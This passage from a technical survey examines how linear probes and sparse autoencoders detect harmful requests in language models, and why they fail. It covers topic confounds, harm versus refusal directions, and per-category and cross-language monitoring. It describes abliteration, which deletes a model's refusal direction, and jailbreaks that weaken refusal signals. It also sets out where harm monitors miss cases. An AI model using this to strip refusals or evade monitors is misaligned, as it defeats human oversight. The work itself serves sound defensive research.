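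Schwarz ran something close to this test on harmful requests. Classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs, for three models whose broadly trained probes had scored 0.701–0.812. This suggests that the training data explains the difference, but Schwarz also changed the layers, prompt format and token pooling, which may have contributed.

A poor result on the test is harder to interpret. Suppose the noise of 0.4 is present in each of a hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, and the developer has 70 matched pairs. The errors in the two averages then add up across dimensions, and the mean difference has a cosine of only about 0.23 with the act direction. The AUROC on new pairs would be about 0.65, even though the concepts don't overlap. Schwarz's results suggest that noise in real models is much less spread out than this, but a developer with few pairs should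 still rule out estimation error before attributing a poor result to the model.

A probe may also perform well on held-out pairs without detecting harm, because the harmful and legitimate halves may differ in some new way. If the legitimate halves all contain the word "authorised", for instance, the probe could detect that word instead. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) addresses a similar problem for probes that detect true statements. In plain sentences about cities, the true ones tend to contain closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China", while in negated sentences the false ones do. The paper reports that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets, presumably because such features no longer predicted the label.

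### Correcting for covariance

Good matched pairs take a lot of work to write and check, so it would be convenient to remove the topic by calculation instead. The standard way is to multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The matrix Σ describes how much hidden states vary within each class, and which directions vary together. In the perpendicular example it is diagonal, so the formula divides the mean difference along each direction by the variance along that direction. If prompts with the same label vary widely in topic, the formula gives topic less weight.

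Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that this direction gives the highest possible AUROC if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a two-concept model much like the one here. They call the mean difference, which is the direction the hidden state moves when the concept changes, the "pattern". They call the corrected version the "filter". A linear probe can best read the concept along the filter, which cancels interference from whatever else varies. With a cosine of 0.6, the filter would be the compromise direction that reached 0.93. But their derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of the others in the data used to fit the direction, which isn't true of broad safety datasets.

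The two-concept model shows how much independent variation the correction needs. Suppose some of the harmless training prompts are legitimate requests about the dangerous subject, with t = 2 and a = 0, and the rest are unrelated to it. As before, the test is to separate harmful from legitimate prompts on that subject, with the two concepts' directions perpendicular and the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts.

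| Share of harmless training prompts on the dangerous subject | Mean difference: AUROC | Mean difference: false alarms | Corrected: AUROC | Corrected: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 70% | 0.79 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 67% | 0.91 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 100% | 0.96 | 20% | 0.96 | 20% |

With 10% of such prompts, the plain mean difference barely improves, because the average harmless prompt still has a t of only 0.2. The correction does much better because harmless prompts now vary in topic, which raises the average within-class variance to 0.34 along the topic direction, compared with 0.16 along the act direction.

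Without any such prompts, the correction doesn't change the probe's direction. The variance is 0.16 in both directions, so the formula divides both parts of the mean difference by the same number. More varied prompts don't help if topic and act change in proportion. If some harmful prompts had t = 1 and a = 0.5 and others t = 3 and a = 1.5, the extra spread would lie along (2, 1), the direction of the mean difference, so the correction would still only rescale the probe. Nothing in such data identifies the act as the harmful part, so no fitting method can determine whether the label refers to the act or the topic.

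Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make the same point about concepts in general. Two perfectly correlated concepts can't be separated without further assumptions, but a couple of examples in which they differ make separation possible in theory. To test how much correlation probes tolerate in practice, they generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more and more often in the training set. Logistic probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond that. In the table above, the correlation between topic and harm is 0.58 in the 50% row, 0.90 in the 10% row and 1 in the top row, which corresponds to training a probe to distinguish attack instructions from recipes and homework questions.

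There is also a practical obstacle. With fewer training examples than dimensions, as in Schwarz's main probe, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get around this by adding a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

A very large λ makes the differences between the variances negligible and reduces the result to the plain mean difference. Even a moderate λ weakens the correction. In the 50% row, setting λ to the average of the two variances lowers the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.941.

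The correction also depends on the test data resembling the training data. *The Geometry of Truth* uses it only when the two come from the same distribution, and uses the plain mean difference everywhere else. A monitor's traffic may vary quite differently from the prompts used to fit it. Still, the method seems promising for harmful requests when the training data are varied enough. A corrected probe that Schwarz fitted on 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories of request reached 0.945–0.974 on the matched pairs, without using any of them to fit its direction. The prompt format and pooling also changed, so the correction may not be the only cause of this result.

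### A clean harm feature is not enough

In the two-concept model, noise leads the probe to use the topic, because doing so makes its scores more accurate on the training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use the topic even when the harm feature is perfectly clean.

Their argument concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. In the perpendicular example, with the noise removed and the data centred, harmful prompts sit at (1, 0.5) and harmless ones at (−1, −0.5). A classifier that uses only the act gets every prompt right, with a margin of 0.5. Tilting its direction by 10 degrees towards the topic keeps the accuracy at 100% but widens the margin to 0.67. The margin is widest, at 1.12, in the direction (0.894, 0.447),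 which is also the direction of the mean-difference probe. Training for the widest margin therefore gives the topic twice the weight of the act without improving accuracy.

The general proof also works by tilting a clean classifier. Tilting it by a small angle θ reduces the act's contribution by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the topic's contribution grows in proportion to θ, so the gain always exceeds the loss when the tilt is small enough.

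The proof assumes that the model's representation is frozen and centred on zero, that the concept and the correlated feature have separate coordinates in it, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. It also assumes that the correlated feature separates the two labels among the examples nearest the clean classifier's boundary. This last condition only has to hold for those examples. A dataset could contain plenty of legitimate malware questions, and the probe would still use the topic if the borderline harmful prompts were about malware and the borderline harmless ones were not. Kumar and colleagues show that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the concept occupies a single dimension. In that case, the probe does not use the topic if the borderline examples include both labels on the same topic.

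The result matters for logistic probes because logistic training approaches the widest-margin solution if a linear boundary can separate the data and training runs for long enough. A few hundred prompts in several thousand dimensions are almost always separable. But developers stop early or penalise large weights, so the theorem is only a guide to what their probes will do. The theorem also shows only that the correlated feature gets some weight, which could be small.

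Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions. One used MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, in which words such as "never" and "nobody" often accompany contradictions. Starting with a classifier that ignored these negation words, they repeatedly trained a probe to detect negation and deleted the probe's direction from the hidden states. The classifier would have kept its accuracy if the probes had detected only negation, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data. Deleting enough directions destroys any classifier, so the drop doesn't purely measure the probes' errors. However, in a similar experiment on synthetic text, the damage came sooner when the correlation was stronger. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise reports that classifier probes often achieve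 high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary for it.

Kumar and colleagues propose a score for this kind of reliance. It uses only the groups in which the correlation breaks, which here are legitimate requests about the dangerous subject and harmful requests about other subjects:

spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of a clean probe) |

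The clean probe is trained on data in which the correlated feature never varies, such as prompts that are all about malware. In the two-concept model, the original probe correctly classifies about 30% of the legitimate requests and 0.2% of the harmful ones, an average of 15% if the groups are equal in size. The act-only probe averages 88%, so the score is 0.83, where zero would mean no reliance on the topic. An ordinary test set of attack instructions and recipes can't reveal this reliance because it contains neither group.

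Kumar and colleagues suggest removing a spurious concept from a classifier by writing new examples that break the correlation and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Matched pairs apply the same idea to a risk probe. They acknowledge that the result depends on whether the new examples are diverse and cover every aspect of the spurious concept. Pairs about malware might do little to improve a probe on questions about poisons.

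### What the text leaves out

Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract and an intruder both send a model the same words: "Write an exploit for this server's login page." If the preceding context is also the same, the model computes the same hidden states for both, so any probe gives both requests the same score. If 70% of the people who send this request have permission, blocking them all is wrong 70% of the time and allowing them all is wrong 30% of the time. The probe's AUROC on these requests is 0.5 because they all get the same score. Perpendicular directions, unlimited training data and a nonlinear probe would not change these results.

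A general result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers less extreme cases too. Processing a message can lose information about a property but never add any:

I(label; hidden states) ≤ I(label; text)

The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the inequality to grammatical properties of sentences, but it holds for any label, including "authorised". Activations can still be useful, because a model can turn information that is hard to extract from the words into a form that a simple probe can read. But they can't supply information about authorisation that is missing from the text. When it is missing, a probe can at best guess from clues in the wording, which are unreliable because anyone can type "I have permission".

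Such requests are common in security work. Three experts reviewed 300 candidates for *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity requests that includes only those on which all three agreed. A third of the final 150 are requests that the experts agreed were ambiguous, because the capability has both legitimate and harmful uses or because the authorisation, target or setting is incomplete. The benchmark treats both limited help and refusal as plausible responses to these requests. A probe trained to label them firmly as "harmful" or "harmless" would have to learn a distinction that the experts couldn't find in the text.

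The missing information has to come from somewhere else. An operator could verify a user's role and add it to the prompt, in which case the hidden states could carry it, or the system could use the role separately from the probe's score. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in high-risk activities such as penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block such requests to its Claude Fable 5 model until it had better ways to allow access only to known good actors. For several other Claude models, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, under which its safeguards interrupt verified security professionals less often.

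## How harm, refusal and related concepts are arranged in real models

Researchers estimate a concept's direction in a trained language model from prompts, using a mean-difference or logistic probe, because they can't look up the true direction. They then compare two estimates by the cosine or angle between them (a cosine of 0 means 90°). Each estimate depends on the layer, token position, pooling and prompts, so the cosine does too.

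### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between chat models' mean hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. Deleting this direction at every layer and token position stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other people have since used the method to remove the refusal direction from many open models, and have published the results as "abliterated" versions.

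The refusal direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because in data like these the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Many researchers later treated the direction as the model's representation of harm and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by using cases where chat models mistakenly refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

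A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, models refused significantly fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared two token positions, the last in the instruction and the last in the template, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

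Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered formed two reference clusters. The researchers then measured which cluster the model's mistakes, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, were closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
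| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the last instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. No neighbouring position showed the grouping by harm in all three models.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the right-hand column. Both positions might encode harm, and the model might misjudge these requests by the time it reaches the end of the template. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction (the mean difference at the instruction token) and the refusal direction (the mean difference at the template token) had a cosine of only about 0.1, but this doesn't settle the question because a single concept could also have different directions at different positions. Ordinary steering also doesn't settle it, because adding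 either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse.

The researchers designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite words. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No", even though that answer means the request is safe.

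The last result suggests that the refusal direction promotes negative words more than it represents a judgment about the request. In an online exchange about the work, one of the authors confirmed that the "refusal rate" plotted for this task is the share of "No" answers. The same author said it is still unknown whether models represent declining to answer, as opposed to producing the words of a refusal.

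Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refuses a harmless request, it often still represents the request internally as harmless. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Its hidden state would probably resemble those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and those of harmful requests only at the end of the template. A monitor that reads the template token would then raise a false alarm because the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' own monitor, Latent Guard, reads the instruction token instead. They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place.

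A later test supports the steering result in one model family but not in another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered newer models along a harm direction in the same kind of task. Steering reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that used pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison.

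Harm is also hard to measure at the end of the instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that which token ended the instruction explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. In the data used, 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. A direction that contains harm could therefore also contain this difference in punctuation, which would affect any cosine computed with that direction. The difference in punctuation would be unlikely to make a model change its answer about whether a cake is dangerous.

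### One label, several directions

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured how much the method matters when the label stays the same. The study tested 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), using a base model (trained only to predict text), a chat model and an abliterated model from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Before fitting, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost no harmless prompt from Alpaca did. Punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

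A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982 on a mix of familiar and new datasets, and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The abliterated models, which had their refusal direction deleted, scored within 0.003 of the chat models. The deletion therefore left the harm signal intact, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. The fitted direction also held most of the signal that its fitting method could find. After Llorente-Saguer removed it and fitted a new one the same way, the AUROC averaged only 0.598 in the chat models.

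Changing how the hidden states were pooled across tokens, though, gave a very different direction. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the direction computed from the largest values across the prompt's tokens with the one computed from the values at the last token, using the same layer and the same chat-formatted prompts. The two directions were 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.29), yet each could rank hidden states pooled the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

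A probe can point well away from the line between the harmful and harmless averages and still separate the two classes. Suppose the averages are 10 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. A probe tilted 73° from that line keeps 29% of the gap, or 2.9 standard deviations, which still gives an AUROC of 0.98. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a probe's direction is the one direction for harm. Llorente-Saguer calls each result a "protocol-specific direction" and leaves open whether the two directions reflect one feature or two. Arditi and colleagues used the last-token method for refusal, so the 73° angle could come from the change in pooling, the difference between harm and refusal, or both.

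Further training can move the direction too. In three of the families, the harm directions of the base and chat models were 17° to 39° apart, and the base model's direction worked nearly as well on the chat model as the chat model's own. In Gemma 3 the angle was 73°, and the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at a 1% false-alarm rate. A direction fitted to the chat model itself caught 75.1%, so the harm signal was still there.

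### What refusal depends on

Two directions can be nearly perpendicular even when the model uses one concept to compute the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on a model's broader representation of right and wrong. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. It derived moral directions from three datasets of moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios by contrasting moral with neutral text.

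The test needed pairs of matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's run on its partner, at the attention heads that write to the last template token. This shifted both the refusal signal and the moral-judgment signal. Further runs copied only the part of the activations that lay along a limited number of moral directions, to see how much of each shift remained. These are the results for 42 pairs:

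| Moral directions copied | Share of the judgment shift that remained | Share of the refusal shift that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full shift, and about 76% of the shift came from outside the 16 moral directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the refusal shift. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal. Some of the evidence is weak, because a confidence interval for a closely related difference included zero, and OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of the tests.

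In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the refusal shift and 79% of the judgment shift, while a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the refusal shift. Refusal in Llama therefore appears to depend on moral content well beyond harm. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

This contrast does not appear in the cosines. The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgment directions was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, so someone who looked only at these values would conclude that the two concepts are equally separate in both models.

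Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also show why a cosine should be compared with those of random directions at the same token position. The typical cosine of 0.016 between random directions applies when hidden states use all 4,096 dimensions. At the last template token, they vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in these models, and random directions in 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.26. In Reblitz-Richardson's random comparisons there, the 95th percentile was between 0.41 and 0.51, depending on the model, so a cosine of 0.3 could easily arise by chance at this position, although it would be remarkable at most others.

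The choice of prompts can matter as much as the token position. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction measured later in the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson derived both directions at the instruction token from overlapping sets of prompts, the similarity was 0.977, a result Reblitz-Richardson calls close to tautological.

### Is harm one direction or many?

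Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate logistic probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, in Llama 3.1 8B. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions span. Their measure is the effective rank, the smallest number of components that account for a chosen share of the directions' total squared length:

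K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95 }

The σ values are the singular values of the 55 directions, from largest to smallest. In every layer except the second-to-last, K was 1, meaning that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total.

If all 55 directions had the same length and the same cosine ρ with one another, the first component would account for (1 + 54ρ)/55 of the total. For that share to reach 95%, ρ would have to be about 0.95, which means an angle of about 18° between any two directions, and the probes for weapons and employment scams would be nearly identical.

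This may reflect the training data more than harm itself. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts, and all the probes used the same ten everyday instructions from Alpaca as safe examples. Any consistent difference between those instructions and questions about dangerous subjects would appear in all 55 directions. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. Shah and colleagues then combined them into one classifier and tested it on harmful requests from another dataset and on school mathematics problems, where average accuracy fell to 65%. Accuracy for probes on the residual stream fell from 89% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

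Nine of the ten words that the probes scored highest for weapons at layer 16 were also in the top ten for data theft at layer 19. They included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which look more like traces of news reports than signs of danger.

A distant baseline can make any group of categories look alike. Suppose the average hidden states for two kinds of harm are 2 units apart. If the harmless average is 10 units from their midpoint, at right angles to the line between them, the directions from it to the two harmful averages are only 11° apart. Moving the harmless average to 1 unit from the midpoint widens the angle to 90°, although the harmful prompts are arranged exactly as before. Everyday instructions are probably a distant baseline for every dangerous subject, while legitimate requests about the same subjects would be a much closer one.

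With more data, the harm categories look less alike, even against Alpaca. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace used about 1,000 training prompts for each of seven categories in Olmo 3 7B. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight group. The direction for privacy violations was furthest from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Some of this pattern was already present in the untrained model, so part of it must come from the prompts' vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent.

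Refusal isn't perfectly uniform either. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* describes one dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B alongside several smaller ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of self-referential ones in Gemma 2 9B and found directions about 75° apart. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, although different kinds of refusal have different directions, steering along any of them has much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that even perpendicular directions need not act independently when researchers intervene on them.

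On balance, the evidence favours a component that many kinds of harm share, plus a component specific to each kind. Their apparent sizes depend heavily on which harmless prompts researchers subtract as a baseline.

### Textual and physical danger

The gap between kinds of risk matters most when a monitor trained on one kind is applied to another. Language models increasingly plan tasks for robots, where an instruction can be dangerous without containing any alarming words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, distinguish textual danger, as in "ignite the curtain", from physical danger, as in "microwave an egg". They used 600 household tasks, of which 300 were safe, 113 textually dangerous and 187 physically dangerous. For each kind of danger, they trained a logistic probe to separate the dangerous tasks from the safe ones, using hidden states at the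 last token of the instruction, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states.

| Qwen2.5 model | Angle between probes | Angle between mean differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 75.9° | 49.1° |
| 7B | 74.2° | 54.6° |
| 14B | 71.6° | 63.2° |
| 32B | 71.9° | 67.7° |

Judging by the mean differences, the two kinds of danger move apart as the models grow. The probes, if anything, suggest the opposite.

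The 76° angle also exaggerates the separation, because two probes trained on different samples would differ even if the concept were the same. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues randomly divided the 300 dangerous tasks into groups of 113 and 187 and trained probes on them, for the 3B model only. The angle averaged 60°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, compared with 76° for the real division in the same test. The difference is far too large to be chance, but most of the 76° would appear even with a random division. As a rough correction, dividing the real cosine by the random one (0.24/0.49) gives 0.48, or about 61°. This is approximate partly because the two probes share the same safe tasks. An angle of about 61° is still wide enough for a probe to detect one danger and miss the other.

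This happened with one existing method, which compares hidden states with typical examples of safe and unsafe text. When Wang and colleagues applied it to physical danger, it detected only 9.6–19.3% of cases across the Qwen2.5 models. Their own probe, trained on both kinds of danger, detected about 80% of the physical cases and raised false alarms on 11.7–13.7% of safe tasks.

On the 3B model, a cut-off along the textual direction misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks, and one along the physical direction misclassified 159. Using both directions together misclassified 148. The probe on the full hidden state made roughly half as many errors, so it must have used information that neither mean difference captures.

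Some of that information was probably vocabulary. A TF-IDF classifier detected 70.1% of the physical cases in this dataset, because the safe and dangerous tasks were written separately. Wang and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 instructions in which the danger comes from combining an object with a place, such as a metal fork and a microwave. Each object and each place appears about equally often in safe and dangerous instructions. On this set, TF-IDF scored an AUROC of 0.497, which is about chance, while a probe on the 3B model reached 0.718 on combinations it had not seen. The model seems to represent something about physical danger, though the signal is weak.

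An angle near 73° turns up for several quite different reasons:

| What differs between the two directions | Model | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling (Llorente-Saguer) | Four small chat models | 73° on average |
| Chat training (Llorente-Saguer) | Gemma 3 1B | 73° |
| Kind of refusal (*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*) | Gemma 2 9B | 75° |
| Kind of danger (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 3B–32B | 72–76° |

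Both sides are labelled "harmful" in the first two rows. Without a control such as the random division, nobody could tell from the angle alone whether two probes measure different risks or the same risk in different ways.

### Harm and language

Harm can also overlap with properties unrelated to risk. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied its overlap with the language of the prompt. They translated 7,745 English questions about harmful uses of technology into seven other languages and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders to pick the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified each language. They then found each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features and averaged the results.

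In the late layers, where the harm features were most informative, this average was 0.296 in Llama and 0.345 in Qwen. It reached 0.570 for Hindi in Qwen but was only 0.077–0.129 in Gemma. Choosing the highest of five cosines inflates these figures a little, but random directions in spaces of this size would still average only about 0.02.

This overlap causes little trouble if all the prompts are in one language. But if a monitor applies one threshold to several languages, a threshold set on English prompts could produce more false alarms in Hindi. Upadhyaya and Sikdar didn't test this, but they did find that switching off the harm features in Llama and Qwen often also changed the language of the reply.

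These harm features predict harmful replies, not harmful requests, so a feature that is active when the model is about to comply could count as one. Some of the difference between models could also come from the autoencoders, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Google's published ones for Gemma.

### Reading a specific risk

An operator may want a monitor to report "weapons" or "fraud" instead of just "risky", for instance because the two need different responses. Training one probe per category doesn't guarantee this, because the weapons probe may still act as a general risk probe. For example, if the directions for weapons and fraud have a cosine of 0.95, a fraudulent request that lies exactly along the fraud direction scores 95% as high on the weapons probe as an equally strong request about weapons.

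*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to isolate the specific part. It computes a harm vector v_c for each of 11 risk categories, from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and a general vector v_g from pairs drawn from all the categories. It then removes the general component:

r_c = v_c − (v_c·v̂_g)v̂_g

where v̂_g is v_g rescaled to length one. The remainder r_c is perpendicular to the general direction by construction, so a cosine of zero between them is not a finding about the model. It may also be small. Directions that have a cosine of 0.95 with one another have a cosine of about 0.97 with their common component, which leaves a remainder with only 22% of the original length. The noise doesn't shrink with it, so a probe that says which risk is present can be much less reliable than one that says some risk is present.

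Textual and physical danger, by contrast, have directions far enough apart that a general probe fitted mostly on dangerous text may hardly respond to a fork in a microwave. Removing a shared component can't make the probe detect a category that was missing from its training data.

Removing the general component doesn't remove the topic either. Unless the harmless prompts also cover weapons, what is left for weapons may mostly represent the topic, and a museum curator's question about antique rifles would score high. A weapons probe needs negative examples that include both legitimate questions about weapons and harmful requests about other subjects, which train it not to flag a request for harm alone.

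## Whether sparse autoencoders separate the concepts

If a risk probe makes errors because the directions for different concepts overlap, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might help. An SAE describes each hidden state with a few directions from a large dictionary. It could turn a hidden state that mixes malware, a request for instructions and an intent to harm into a short list with a separate strength for each, and developers could train the probe on that list instead.

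### The case for a cleaner dictionary

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on harmful requests. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own SAE feature or small group of features. A probe limited to a handful of those features would have little capacity to learn coincidental patterns in the training data, so it should handle new kinds of prompts better than an ordinary probe, which can use every dimension of the hidden state. People could also see what the probe relied on by reading descriptions of its features.

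A sparse autoencoder can't add information that the hidden state lacks, so any advantage it offers would have to come from making the right pattern easier to learn.

Even a perfect SAE wouldn't fix bad training data. In the earlier two-concept example, the topic differed twice as much between harmful and harmless training prompts as the harmful act did. A perfect SAE would measure the topic and the act separately, but a probe limited to the one feature that differs most between the groups would use the topic. Its AUROC for harmful against legitimate requests on that topic would be 0.5, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary probe. The SAE would help in this case only if a developer read the feature names and chose the act instead, which would give an AUROC of 0.96.

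### How dictionaries fall short

In practice, SAE dictionaries separate concepts imperfectly, partly because SAEs are trained to reconstruct hidden states accurately using few active features, which can conflict with having one concept per feature.

One result is feature absorption, in which a broad feature stops firing on inputs that activate a narrower one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for malware and another for ransomware, a kind of malware. A text about ransomware should activate both, but the SAE can build the malware direction into the ransomware feature and leave the malware feature off. It then reconstructs the hidden state equally well with one active feature instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this lowers the sparsity penalty whenever the narrower concept sometimes occurs. A monitor that reads only the malware feature would then miss ransomware, although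 the feature might look accurate on most other malware.

SAEs can also merge concepts that occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has fewer features than the model and some of the model's features are correlated. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models. Suppose an SAE has a malware feature but none for harmful acts, and 30% of malware texts request a harmful act of strength 1. If the malware feature's direction contains no harm, the average squared error from the missing harm is 0.30. Adding 0.3 of the harm direction to the malware direction reduces the error to 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The rebuilt hidden states then contain the same 0.3 of harm whether the user wants to spread the malware or remove it. Chanin and colleagues suspect this merging is a main reason SAEs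 do worse than supervised methods.

Other features fire on seemingly unrelated things or have misleading descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, though its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as firing on strings of numbers, distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUROC of 0.782. A developer choosing features by their descriptions would have rejected the Italy feature.

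A dictionary of separate directions also leaves out how concepts relate, such as the order of the days of the week. In addition, a model may spread one behaviour over many directions. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which changing the model's refusal behaviour meant switching off 2,538 SAE features, and "backup" features became active as others were suppressed. If refusal is spread that widely, a probe on a handful of features would detect little of it.

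### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Smith and colleagues trained their probes on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and put harmful text inside harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

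An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did well on familiar test prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new data, where SAEs were supposed to help most. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the original SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on its reconstructed hidden states, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. A developer who checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

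The ordinary probe's score of 0.999 is far above what Schwarz's broadly trained probes achieved on matched pairs. Smith and colleagues' training data may explain some of the gap, because it includes harmful texts inside word-counting tasks, which breaks the link between dangerous vocabulary and the label "harmful". Such tasks are probably also easier to recognise than a legitimate question about malware.

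Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks on the same model. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a developer who uses validation data to choose the best method for each task. With plenty of data, the developer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic probes, they were not meaningfully better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

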